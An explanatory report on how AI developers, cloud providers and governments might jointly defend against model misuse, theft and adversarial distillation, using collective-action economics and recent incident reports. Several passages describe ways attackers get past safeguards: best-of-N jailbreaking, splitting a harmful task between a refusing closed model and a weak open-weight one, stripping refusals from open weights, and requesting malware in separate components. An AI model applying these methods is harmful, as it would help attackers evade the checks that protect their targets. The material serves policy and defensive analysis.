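# Coordination among AI developers on misuse and security: what one company cannot do alone, and how joint defence is built

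## How AI models are sold, misused and guarded

In February 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, reported that three Chinese companies had copied Claude's abilities through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic listed its own countermeasures but acknowledged that "no company can solve this alone", and it asked AI developers, cloud providers and policymakers for a coordinated response. By August, OpenAI, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and more than 100 others had joined Anthropic in an open letter urging governments and technology companies to act on cyberattacks, as Sabin (2026) reported in *Tech giants warn time is running out to prepare for AI threats*.

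Anthropic has an interest in the February claim because it sells the product that the three companies copied. It also favours US export controls on advanced chips, and it presents the copying as a further reason for them. By saying it cannot solve the problem alone, it is also asking others to share the burden. These interests don't make the claim false. The most direct way to check it is to look at what one company can see and stop by itself, which depends on how a given user reached the model.

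### Four routes to a model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, and the software that runs them. With a closed model, the developer keeps the file private and answers requests over the internet. All use passes through machines run by the developer or a cloud provider, so that company can monitor and block it. An open-weight model is one whose file the developer publishes, so anyone can download, run and alter it.

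Suppose someone gives a model the address of a hospital's login server and asks it to find a flaw and write a program that gets in. A security tester hired by the hospital and an extortionist might send the same request. A defender can't tell from the text which of them is asking, so they have to look at the context. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, sorts the signals into four groups: what the request asks for, whose account and payment details are attached to it, which network address it comes from, and how the customer behaves over time. CNAS made the list for detecting attempts to copy models, but it works just as well for the hospital request.

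The simplest route is the developer's own service, either an app or an application programming interface (API). A customer's software sends requests through the API using a secret key tied to an account. When the hospital request reaches the developer's machines, the model may refuse it because it was trained to. Automatic filters, usually smaller models called classifiers, can scan the request and the answer and block either. The developer may also keep a record, so its staff can review it later and close the account. CNAS judges that the developer has a near-total view of all four kinds of signal on this route.

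Developers give up part of that view to customers who want privacy. By default, OpenAI keeps logs that may include prompts and responses for up to 30 days, but approved customers can have their content left out. Those customers are then responsible for making sure their own users follow OpenAI's rules. If the extortionist is using an app that such a customer built, nobody at OpenAI can go back and read what he asked last week. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw a customer's exemption when it needs to investigate or prevent severe harm.

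Anthropic has gone further for its most capable models, requiring 30 days of data retention since 9 June 2026 on every platform that sells them, with temporary exemptions for some organisations. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that retention is needed because some attacks show up only across many requests. In "best-of-N jailbreaking", for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. A filter that judges each message separately and keeps no records cannot detect the series.

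The second route runs through a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing power and often sells access to other companies' models. The hospital request may then never reach the developer. On Amazon Bedrock, the model service of AWS, Amazon copies the developer's software into accounts that only Amazon's team operates. The developer has no access to the logs, prompts or answers, according to AWS's *Data protection* guide. AWS monitors the traffic instead. According to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* guide, AWS keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days by default, and its staff may review whatever the classifiers flag. For most OpenAI models it keeps only the flagged traffic. AWS does not share the retained material with the developer, and it can suspend a customer who breaks the rules. Claude on Bedrock still has the refusals that Anthropic trained into it,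 but AWS is responsible for noticing the extortionist and cutting him off.

Other cloud arrangements divide the work differently. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry* describes a service that Microsoft sells and Anthropic operates, on either company's infrastructure, whichever the customer picks. Even when the model runs on Microsoft's infrastructure, Anthropic reviews the content that its safety systems flag. Amazon also offers a second product, Claude Platform on AWS, for which Anthropic handles the retained data itself. Different companies may therefore monitor two customers who both use Claude through Amazon, so anyone planning a joint defence needs to know which product a customer uses as well as which provider.

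Resellers are the third route. Some disclose where they send each request, such as OpenRouter, which gives software makers a single connection to many companies' models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a less open kind, which they call shadow APIs. These services use the reseller's own key to sell indirect access to closed models in countries where the developer doesn't offer them, and they don't document where requests go. The researchers searched the code behind academic papers and found 17 such services and 187 papers that had used them. Individuals with no transparent identity ran 15 of the 17 services.

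When the hospital request comes through a shadow API, the developer can read it, but the account belongs to the reseller and may also carry requests from many honest customers. Banning the account cuts off everyone using it until the reseller opens another. Only the reseller could single out the extortionist, and an anonymous reseller has little reason to try. Buyers also may not get the model they paid for. Zhang and colleagues tested 24 model offerings from three of the services, and 11 failed a check that identifies a model from its characteristic answers. Such checks are probabilistic, and a sample drawn from researchers' code is weak evidence of how criminals buy access. Still, a largely anonymous market that can supply the work behind 187 papers can also supply other customers, including criminals.

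On the fourth route, the user downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a machine he controls. The hospital request never leaves that machine, so nobody else sees it, and there is no account to close. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on the governance of open-weight models, notes that developers cannot recall such models once they are released, and that users can get round the built-in safeguards by further training or clever prompting. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, which summarises this year's International AI Safety Report, likewise describes misuse of these models as harder to prevent and trace.

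Running a large model takes expensive hardware, so many people use open-weight models through a cloud provider, which can monitor their use much as it would for a closed model. Open-weight models have also trailed the best closed ones, by less than a year according to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Guarding a closed model therefore delays attackers who need the newest abilities, but does much less against those who can manage with last year's.

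### Misuse, theft and copying

Developers guard against three different things, which public discussion often runs together.

Misuse occurs when a person or group uses a model to cause serious harm, such as a cyberattack or work on a biological weapon. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) point out that the system may work exactly as designed and that the danger lies in the user's intent. The extortionist's hospital request is therefore misuse, even though the tester's identical request is not.

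Theft means taking the parameter file itself, either by breaking into the developer's computers or with an insider's help. The thief can then run and alter the model unobserved, just as a user of an open-weight model can.

Adversarial distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking the model file. Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of another, the "teacher", so that the student picks up some of the teacher's abilities. It is an ordinary technique. Developers use it to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models, and OpenAI sells tools that let business customers do something similar. It becomes adversarial when a company collects another company's outputs at scale and against that company's terms. The individual requests can look harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt asking for careful data analysis, which is unremarkable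 on its own but suggests distillation when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

Definitions of adversarial distillation vary. CNAS limits the term to extraction on behalf of a foreign adversary or of entities under its jurisdiction or direction, so a US start-up that did the same thing to a US rival would fall outside it. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body, has no such limit. It emphasises the safety risk that a copy may reproduce a model's abilities without its protections. This risk links copying to misuse and makes it a public concern as well as a commercial one. The Forum mostly writes that this may happen, but in discussing coding skills it states that distilled models learn little or none of the original's safety training. Anthropic calls it unlikely that copied models keep the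 safeguards. Neither the Forum's document nor Anthropic's offers tests of copied models to support these statements.

From here on, "safeguards" means the measures that stop misuse. The usual ones are trained refusals, automatic filters, customer identity checks, monitoring of use over time, and bans. Some also help against copying, since a monitoring team that looks for coordinated accounts will find copiers as well as criminals. Developers also add measures specifically against copying, such as hiding a model's full step-by-step reasoning from users, which they usually do because it makes especially good training material. To prevent theft, they rely on cybersecurity and on programmes to catch disloyal insiders.

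A developer can also restrict who gets a model. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, Claude Mythos 5.2 is currently available only to approved partners, while Claude Fable 5.2, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, is on general sale.

No single safeguard is reliable, so developers combine several, which is called defence in depth. In tests that the *International AI Safety Report* summarised in November 2025, sophisticated attackers given ten attempts still got past the safeguards about half of the time. Trained refusals are part of the model and stay in every copy until somebody removes them, but whoever runs the service controls the filters, customer checks, monitoring and bans, so these don't apply when someone runs the model on a private machine.

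### The companies and governments involved

The main US developers are Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. Their Chinese competitors include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, the three companies that Anthropic accuses of copying Claude. All three publish open-weight models. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, and customers there cannot reach OpenAI's API directly, which is one reason the reseller market exists.

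The three large US cloud providers, AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure, have mixed incentives. Google develops frontier models and also sells its rivals' models. CNAS observes that cloud providers gain from offering the widest possible choice, and that they offer models from the same Chinese companies accused of copying. A provider loses less than Anthropic does if Claude's lead shrinks.

Governments set the export, competition and privacy rules that all these companies work under, and they hold intelligence about attackers that no company has. In April 2026 the White House's science and technology office said that foreign entities, mainly in China, were distilling US frontier models on an industrial scale, and a committee of the House of Representatives unanimously backed a bill to identify and punish those responsible. Chinese regulators also have a role, because China's rules for AI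 services apply to resellers who operate there.

The developers' shared institution is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) lists the same six members in December 2025, without xAI or any Chinese developer. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, a company that wants to join must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, publicly acknowledge that these models pose risks to public safety, and help fund the Forum for at least three years. The Forum works on best practice and research, and since March 2025 its members have had an agreement to share information about threats. The entry conditions limit membership to large firms that already accept the case for safety work, which probably makes agreement easier. They also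 leave out some of the companies that a blocked attacker might turn to.

### Collective action problems

A collective action problem arises when everyone in a group would be better off if they all contributed to something, but each member does even better by leaving it to the others. For example, ten households might share a building whose street door doesn't lock. Each household values a lock at more than a tenth of its price, but gains most if the other nine pay for it, so the door may stay unlocked for years. Economists call it free-riding when a household benefits from the lock without paying for it.

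Grey and Segerie see the same pattern among AI developers. A company gains when its competitors improve their security, because the whole field becomes harder to attack, but it would rather not bear the cost of improving its own. They add that strong measures at one company give limited protection if attackers can exploit a weaker system elsewhere.

Some problems that several companies share don't have this structure. A developer whose model a rival is copying already has a strong commercial reason to stop the copying, whatever anyone else does. It may still fail because the traffic runs through a cloud provider whose logs it cannot read, but then it lacks information, and the remedy is different from the one for free-riding. The hospital request is closer to the unlocked door. If Anthropic bans the extortionist and he gets the same help from another company's model the next day, Anthropic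 has used resources on the ban without making the hospital any safer.

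## Sorting the problems one company can solve from those it cannot

We can tell a private security problem from a collective one by asking whether a given protective step is worthwhile for the company that takes it, and how much harm the step prevents if no other company does the same.

### How separate efforts add up

A public good benefits people whether or not they contributed to it. Economists traditionally assumed that the amount a group gets is the sum of its members' contributions. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other possibilities. Under a weakest-link rule, the group gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides, as when each person forges one link of a chain. Under a best-shot rule, it gets as much as its largest contributor provides, so one member's success is enough for everyone.

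Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied these rules to computer systems and called simple addition "total effort". He illustrated them with a city's defences. Defence is a total-effort problem if the wall's strength depends on everyone's combined labour. It is a weakest-link problem if attackers climb over the wall at its lowest point, and a best-shot problem if the city has several walls and only the highest matters.

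Varian then worked out who builds when each party acts only in its own interest. With total effort, the party with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the building and the others free-ride. In the weakest-link case, the party with the lowest ratio sets the level for everyone, because nobody gains by building higher than the lowest point. Adding parties to a varied group therefore helps a total-effort defence, since one may be very keen, and harms a weakest-link defence, since one may be very reluctant.

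Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide a best-shot good more severely than an additive one, because only one party has to act and each can hope that somebody else will. They underprovide a weakest-link good less severely than an additive one, because anyone who holds back also lowers their own protection. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found this pattern in experiments where players moved in turn, and offered it as one reason why people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts.

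In many security problems, a company can also suffer from another company's carelessness, however careful it is itself. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) studied this in *Interdependent Security*, using airline baggage as an example. Heal and Kunreuther (2004), in a sequel with the same title, recall the bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988. Terrorists checked it in at Malta with an airline that did little screening, and staff at Frankfurt and London did not inspect it because they assumed that somebody had done so at the start.

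In Kunreuther and Heal's model, two airlines each decide whether to screen the bags they check in. An airline that doesn't screen has a 10% chance of loading a bomb onto its own plane and a 20% chance of passing one to the other airline. An explosion costs 1,000. Screening saves an airline 100 on average if the other airline also screens, and only 80 if it doesn't, because 20% of the time a bomb from the other airline would have destroyed the plane anyway.

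The price of screening decides what kind of problem the airlines have:

- Below 80, each screens whatever the other does, so the problem is private.
- Between 80 and 100, each screens only if the other does.
- Between 100 and 280, neither screens, although both would be better off if both did.
- Above 280, which is what each expects to lose when neither screens, screening costs the pair more than it saves them.

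An engineer who makes a safeguard cheaper may do as much for cooperation as a diplomat. The threat stays the same, but a problem that needed an agreement can become one that each company solves in its own interest.

### Three cases with five firms

An example with round numbers makes it easier to see which remedy fits. Suppose there are five identical AI firms, and "guarding" means taking one particular protective step. The table shows what a firm loses in each situation, including anything it spends on guarding.

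| | All five guard | Nobody guards | Only this firm guards | Only this firm doesn't guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 2 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Case B | 4 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Case C | 4 | 3 | 7 | 3 |

In Case A, the attack gets through if any of the five firms is unguarded, and each firm then loses 3. Guarding costs each firm 2. When all five guard, a firm that stops would save 2 but lose 3, so none wants to stop. If none guards, a firm that starts alone spends 2 and still suffers the attack, for a total loss of 5, so none wants to go first. Both situations are stable, so the firms can stay unguarded even though they would all prefer that everyone guard.

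These firms hold back because they doubt each other. A firm pays 2 to avoid losing 3, so it will guard only if it thinks the chance that all four others guard is above two thirds. If it judges them separately, it has to be just over 90% sure of each one. With ten firms, the figure would be nearly 96%. The firms need assurance, meaning good evidence that the others are guarding, such as an outside audit or a common starting date. They don't need to threaten penalties, because no firm gains by breaking its word. But the assurance has to cover everyone, because if four firms guard and one doesn't, the four lose 5 each. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), which deals with systems of interacting AI agents, draws the same lesson for regulators, that compliance by the major companies isn't enough where the weakest link determines the outcome.

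Persuading one firm can sometimes lead the rest to follow, which economists call tipping. Heal and Kunreuther give an example with three unequal airlines. Screening would cost 85 each for airlines 1 and 2 and 200 for airline 3, which is also the most likely to pass on a bomb. While nobody screens, screening is worth only 63 to airline 1 or 2, so neither begins. If an industry association or a government makes airline 3 screen, the value to each of the others rises to 90 and they follow voluntarily. Expected losses fall from 433 to 85 for airlines 1 and 2, and from 352 to 200 for airline 3. Airlines 1 and 2 could even profit by paying airline 3 to start. So it makes sense to begin with the firm that endangers the others most, even if it is the hardest to convince. In Case A, where the firms are identical, four of them must act before the fifth will follow.

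Case B is about free-riding. Each of the five firms loses 10, minus 2 for every firm that guards, and guarding costs a firm 4. When one firm guards, it saves every firm 2, so the group gains 10 at a cost of 4. But the firm that guards saves only 2 for itself, which leaves it 2 worse off whatever the others do. So no firm guards and each loses 10, though each would lose only 4 if they all guarded.

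Assurance doesn't help here, because even a firm that is certain the other four will guard loses only 2 if it doesn't guard, compared with 4 if it does. The firms need an enforceable agreement, with a penalty of more than 2 for any firm that stops guarding. The penalty needn't be a fine. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' trade association could require screening, and that its members could refuse transferred bags from any airline that doesn't comply. An agreement can also help its members without including every firm. If three of the five firms bind themselves to guard, each of the three loses 8 instead of the 10 it would lose with no agreement, while the two outsiders lose only 4 each.

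*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) applied the idea of a collective action problem to competing AI companies. It lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely: high trust, shared upside, low exposure, low advantage and shared downside. "Exposure" is what a company loses by cooperating when others don't, and "advantage" is what it gains by holding back when others cooperate. Exposure is equal in Case A and Case B, since a lone guard is 2 worse off in both than if nobody guarded, but a firm can gain by cheating only in Case B. Much of the dispute about AI also concerns this incentive to cheat. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), which compared papers on AI safety and AI ethics, reports broad agreement that competition undermines precautions. The papers disagree mainly about whether anyone can make cooperation credible and enforceable.

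In Case C, as in Case A, an attack costs each firm 3 unless all five guard against it. But guarding now costs each firm 4, and a successful attack also costs the public 100. Together the firms would spend 20 to avoid losing 15, so they would decline even if they trusted each other completely and a court could enforce any contract. Counting the public's losses, the 20 would avert a loss of 115.

No agreement among the firms can solve this, because the people who would gain aren't party to it, so it takes a public mandate. A fine of more than 1 will keep a firm guarding if all the others do, but it must exceed 4 to make a firm guard when others don't. A government could instead pay the firms slightly more than 5 in total, which would make the bargain worthwhile for them. On airline security, Brookings, a Washington think tank, published a recommendation to combine regulation with insurance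 and third-party inspections, so that the state doesn't have to do all the checking itself.

### Where the real tasks fall

Finding software flaws is the clearest example of a best-shot task. If one researcher finds a flaw in the hospital's login software and the vendor fixes it, every hospital that installs the fix is safe from that attack, and finding the same flaw again adds nothing.

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave selected large US firms early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compared these firms with Chinese technology companies, which Anthropic's terms exclude. The firms with access more than doubled the number of flaws they disclosed and repaired them as quickly as before. The share of their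 flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%. The number of exploited flaws didn't change, so the lower share isn't evidence of fewer attacks, but it suggests that the extra disclosures gave attackers little help.

Outside researchers, who had no access to the model, moved to code that nobody had yet searched, as one would expect in a best-shot problem. Those who had worked only on the selected firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. Mosk's comparison has limits, since Anthropic chose the firms and China has different disclosure rules, but the shift in outside effort is hard to explain without the model.

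In a variation on Case A, one company can largely solve the problem, but it might still go unsolved. The loss is still 3 per firm and the cost of guarding is still 2, but a single guard protects all five firms, so any one firm gains by acting alone. If the five decide without talking, each may wait for another to act. In the equilibrium where all five behave the same way, each acts with a probability of about 10%, which leaves a 60% chance that nobody acts. One firm can remove that danger by publicly announcing that it will act. If guarding cost 4, no firm would act alone, but the five could split the cost of one guard at 0.8 each.

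Tipping doesn't work for tasks like this. Heal and Kunreuther show that when companies can learn from each other's research, each new investor gives the others more reason to wait. That matters little when one success is enough, but it matters more for finding all software flaws, which depends more on total effort because people searching different code add to each other's work. Each user, not Anthropic, also has to install the repairs, and Kunreuther and Heal point out that one unprotected computer on a shared network can expose all the others.

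At first, one company can hold back a release on its own. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) models this as a game in which the AI developer first chooses a release policy, then defenders and attackers compete with the access it gives them. While only one developer has a given ability, its decision determines whether defenders and attackers can use it. Mythos Preview had that kind of lead, with Mosk reporting a score of 57.2 on ExploitBench, a US government test of building working attacks, against 40.7 for OpenAI's strongest model.

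One company can delay the release of a capability only until other developers have equally capable models. After that, any of them can end the restraint by releasing, so the least cautious developer sets the date for all. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) connects the AI industry with the "unilateralist's curse", in which several well-meaning parties can each take a risky step and the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to take it. A company with a six-month lead can therefore give defenders six months to prepare, which may be very valuable, but a longer delay requires other developers to hold back too.

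With dangerous biology requests, whether a company can afford a safeguard is a separate question from whether the safeguard protects the public. Anthropic (2026) reported that it had run filters and related protections against chemical and biological weapons since May 2025, alone and at reasonable cost. It said this when announcing version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks. Some other companies have built similar filters. So a developer can't plausibly claim that it must wait for its rivals before building them.

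The protection, however, depends on what other companies do. A blocked user, like the banned extortionist, can try the next company, so four good filters out of five may achieve little. Most of the loss from a biological attack would also fall on people who have no dealings with any of these companies. Filtering is therefore a weakest-link problem that also has the public harm of Case C. Its low cost should make a mandate fairly easy to bear, but a mandate would still not cover open-weight models that people run privately.

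Each developer has its own commercial reason to resist adversarial distillation, but a copier who finds Claude well defended may collect answers from another company's model instead. Similarly, Kunreuther and Heal observe that a visible burglar alarm protects one house and raises the risk for its neighbours. Sharing information about the accounts involved is closer to total effort, because each report helps every developer recognise the copier a little sooner. But the company that writes the report does the work and may reveal something about its own weaknesses. This is roughly the position in Case B, though less severe because a company can refuse to share with those who give nothing back.

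Protecting a model's parameters is also a private problem up to a point. The parameters are among the developer's most valuable property, so it has reason to pay for security until further protection would cost more than it would lose from a theft. If a thief could use the model to harm thousands of strangers, the public would want the developer to keep spending beyond that point, as in Case C.

A report by the research organisation RAND, which Anthropic cites, judged that stopping top-priority operations by the most capable state attackers is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from the national security community. An agreement among AI companies wouldn't supply that help. So when a company says it can't do something alone, it may need help from the state rather than from its competitors.

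### The objection that the label is an excuse

Any company can describe a burdensome duty as a collective action problem and put it off until others act. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, gives a recent reason to suspect this, because it dropped language implying that the company would pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund identify Anthropic's main justification as a collective action problem, in which less responsible developers could take the lead if Anthropic slowed down alone. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still has a separate section of recommendations for the whole industry.

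OpenAI has faced a similar criticism. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) concludes that the company's policy treats competition as a reason to tolerate more dangerous deployments, never fewer. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that coalitions usually address AI risks best, but notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents.

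The objection holds for steps that a company can afford and that work without anyone else. Williams and Freund name several that Anthropic could have promised, including minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals and board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of ability. None of these depends on what OpenAI or Google does. The biology filters also support the objection. Anthropic had committed to them in advance, and by building them it learned that the cost was reasonable. If it had waited for an industry agreement, it might still believe they were too expensive.

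The objection fails for steps that achieve nothing when one company takes them alone. In Case A, the only firm that guards spends 2 and prevents no harm, and blaming the other firms for not copying it ignores their reasons. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about Anthropic's change but came to see it more favourably. They consider the collective action problem real and prefer candour to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also point out that the old policy had an escape clause in case competitors didn't match it, and that Anthropic kept its existing protections.

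This reply does not answer one of their worries. A pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic thought the danger serious, and it might have moved governments to act. The numbers in Case A leave that benefit out. They show only what a company loses by guarding while the others do not. But the group can reach the better outcome only if one company goes first, because five firms that each promise to guard as soon as the others do will wait indefinitely. The company that goes first loses 2 for as long as it waits for the others. A rich company can reasonably accept that loss for a chance to convince the rest if the safeguard is cheap, but perhaps not if it would have to pause and risk its place in the market.

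A better test of sincerity is whether the company works for the remedy that its own diagnosis implies. If it lobbies against that remedy, it is using the collective problem as an excuse. A company that says it would act but can't trust its rivals should welcome audits of itself. One that says only regulation can solve the problem should campaign for regulation, and Williams and Freund find that Anthropic does less of this than its own reasoning calls for.

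### Where the models mislead

AI companies differ, and one reluctant firm can change the outcome for all of them. Suppose that guarding costs 2 for four of the firms in Case A but 4 for the fifth, a start-up. The start-up would rather lose 3 than spend 4, and if it stays unguarded, the other four have no reason to guard. But each of the four would save 1 if everyone guarded, so together they could offer the start-up as much as 4. It needs only slightly more than 1 to make guarding worthwhile. The payment might be free tools or shared staff.

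Reputation can raise what a firm stands to lose. Trout argues that a disaster comparable to the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would damage the whole AI industry, including companies that had no part in it. If fear of such a disaster raised each firm's own loss in Case C from 3 to 5, guarding at a cost of 4 would become worthwhile for the group, and the firms would need only assurance. Customers can also reward a careful company directly. Grey and Segerie attribute the drug industry's better safety record partly to patients' and doctors' preference for proven medicines, and also to strict approval rules and heavy liability. Buyers of AI find it harder to judge what is safe.

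The cases above describe a single decision, but companies face the same choice repeatedly. In Case B, a firm that stops guarding gains 2 at once, but if the other four respond by stopping permanently, it loses 6 in every later round. Cooperation can then hold without a court, as long as each firm gives the next round at least a quarter of the weight it gives the present one. That condition is fairly easy to meet, but the other firms must also notice the cheating, which is harder because a company can weaken a filter or cut its monitoring staff without anyone outside knowing.

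Liability would change firms' incentives more directly, but its effect depends heavily on the rule. Suppose that in Case C a court makes all five firms share the public's loss of 100 equally whenever an attack succeeds. If nobody guards, each firm loses 23. A firm that guards alone loses 27, so it still won't go first. If only the firms that failed to guard have to pay, a lone guard loses 7 instead of 23, and guarding is the best choice whatever the others do. Varian concludes more generally that in weakest-link problems, courts should set a standard of care and charge those who fall short of it.

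Courts may not manage this. Kunreuther and Heal knew of no case in which a party had to pay for damage to another because it hadn't invested in protection, and they note how hard it is to prove whose lapse let the attacker in. A firm also can't pay more than it owns. If the start-up's assets could cover at most 4 in damages, the threat of a lawsuit wouldn't make it invest in protection when others don't.

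Trout considers whether AI companies could pay a hypothetical $20 billion liability. Based on their 2025 finances, he thinks the large listed firms could and several start-ups plausibly couldn't. But he doubts that inability to pay is the main problem. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI wouldn't behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash, because they believe they are in a race of historic importance.

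As a remedy, Trout proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks through one specialised insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers. He works for a company in AI insurance, so he has a stake in the idea, but it also has support in the older theory. Kunreuther and Heal observe that an ordinary insurer rewards a client only for reducing the client's own losses, while an insurer that covers everyone would also reward the client for making others safer.

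## Tracing misuse that moves from one model to another

When Anthropic bans the extortionist who wanted to break into a hospital's login server, it can no longer see what he does. He may give up, or he may take the same request to another company's model. He could also divide the work among several models so that no company recognises it, or download an open-weight model and remove its refusals. One company's defences miss all three of these ways of continuing, but the evidence on how often attackers use them is uneven.

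### What attackers do after a refusal

In mid-October 2025 a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked for help planning a covert campaign to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who has since become Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. At the end of October the same user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that the campaign had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. OpenAI's investigators found a hashtag from the status report on several websites, next to memes attacking Takaichi.

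The refusal didn't stop the campaign, but it's less clear whether the planning moved to another model. The user described an organisation with hundreds of staff and its own locally run copies of DeepSeek and Qwen, two Chinese open-weight models, so its staff or one of those models could have finished the plan. The evidence is better for the pictures, because one account on the art site Pixiv labelled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated. They did not appear to come from OpenAI's models, so another model probably made them. OpenAI learned about all this only because the user came back for editing, and the refusal would otherwise have appeared to work.

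OpenAI had already noticed attackers using several companies' models. The October edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a Russian influence operation that returned after an earlier ban and used ChatGPT to write prompts, apparently for another company's video model. A group of Chinese-language accounts used ChatGPT to refine a system for phishing (tricking people into handing over passwords or other access). They wanted to run the system on DeepSeek, according to Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025). OpenAI also confirmed to Axios that one actor it had disrupted was the one Anthropic had flagged in a threat report.

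In displacement, a blocked attacker moves elsewhere. Someone may also use several models without having been blocked, such as ChatGPT to write a prompt and a video model to make the video. The effect on defenders is similar, because each company sees only part of the operation and can interrupt only that part.

A more recent case shows how small that part can be. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described a Russian group behind a supposed research centre in Latin America, whose local employees apparently didn't know who they were working for. OpenAI rated the operation's impact as Category 5, the highest of any operation it had disrupted. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and in most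 cases OpenAI did not see them create campaign material with its models. The ban therefore took away the group's tool for writing reports, but it may have done little to stop the propaganda, which people or another company's model could have been producing all along.

### Dividing a task among several models

A provider can judge only the requests it receives. Each request can pass inspection if the harmful purpose is visible only when the requests are seen together.

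Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested how much an attacker could gain by combining models. They paired a strong closed model, which nearly always refused harmful requests, with a weaker open-weight model, which attempted almost anything but often failed. The strong model did the difficult but innocent part of each task, and the weak one did the easy but harmful part.

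In one experiment, researchers tried to get models to write working programs that contained a deliberate security flaw. They tested 300 pairs of programming problems and flaws, and GPT-4 judged the results. Claude 3 Opus, the strong model, never succeeded alone. Llama 2 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, succeeded 2% of the time when asked for the whole program and 3% when it did the two parts separately. Together the two models succeeded 43% of the time. Because Llama gained so little from doing the parts separately, most of the improvement must have come from adding the second model.

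That pair had the largest gain. Mistral 7B, another open-weight model, went from 24% alone to 50% with Claude's help, while a smaller version of Llama reached only 4% with help. The weak model apparently has to be good enough to use the stronger one's work, but a very good one needs less help. On a set of 130 hacking tasks, the best pair succeeded 22% of the time, versus 11% for the better of its two models alone.

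GPT-4 may have misjudged some of the programs, and a language model also wrote the tasks. But in a separate experiment with explicit images, the researchers judged the results themselves without knowing which models had made them. For images of people in unrealistic settings, the two models together succeeded 30% of the time, while neither exceeded 2% alone. Jones and colleagues also didn't try very hard to get past the strong models' refusals, so a skilled attacker might have done better by attacking them directly.

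The findings show a weakness in how developers test models before release. Tests of Claude 3 Opus alone would have recorded refusals and tests of Llama alone would have recorded failures, so both models would have looked safe. A test result can also go out of date without any change to the model, because a new release elsewhere gives attackers another model to combine with it. Jones and colleagues therefore recommend testing models in combination and repeating the tests after release.

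A developer can do much of this testing alone, since open-weight models are free to download. Noticing a divided task in live traffic is much harder, because the developer receives only the innocent part. Later research, including *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), measures defences against attackers who hide their purpose.

OpenAI has also seen a version of this tactic in real use. A Russian-language operator used several ChatGPT accounts to develop tools for stealing passwords. When the model refused direct requests, the operator asked for separate components and, according to OpenAI, probably assembled them elsewhere. OpenAI's investigators could connect the accounts because all of them were on ChatGPT. If the operator had split the accounts between two companies, each company would have seen only part of the evidence.

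### Open-weight models without their safeguards

Trained refusals are the only safeguard that stays with a model once its weights are public, and users can often remove them easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests frontier models.

Some developers of open-weight models try to limit misuse. In August 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai judged its new model, GLM-5.3, so capable of finding and exploiting security flaws that it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks. In the meantime it gave selected security partners controlled access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The journalists Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai also screened risky requests, monitored the model's work and trained it to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai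 argued that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not only to a few companies with closed models.

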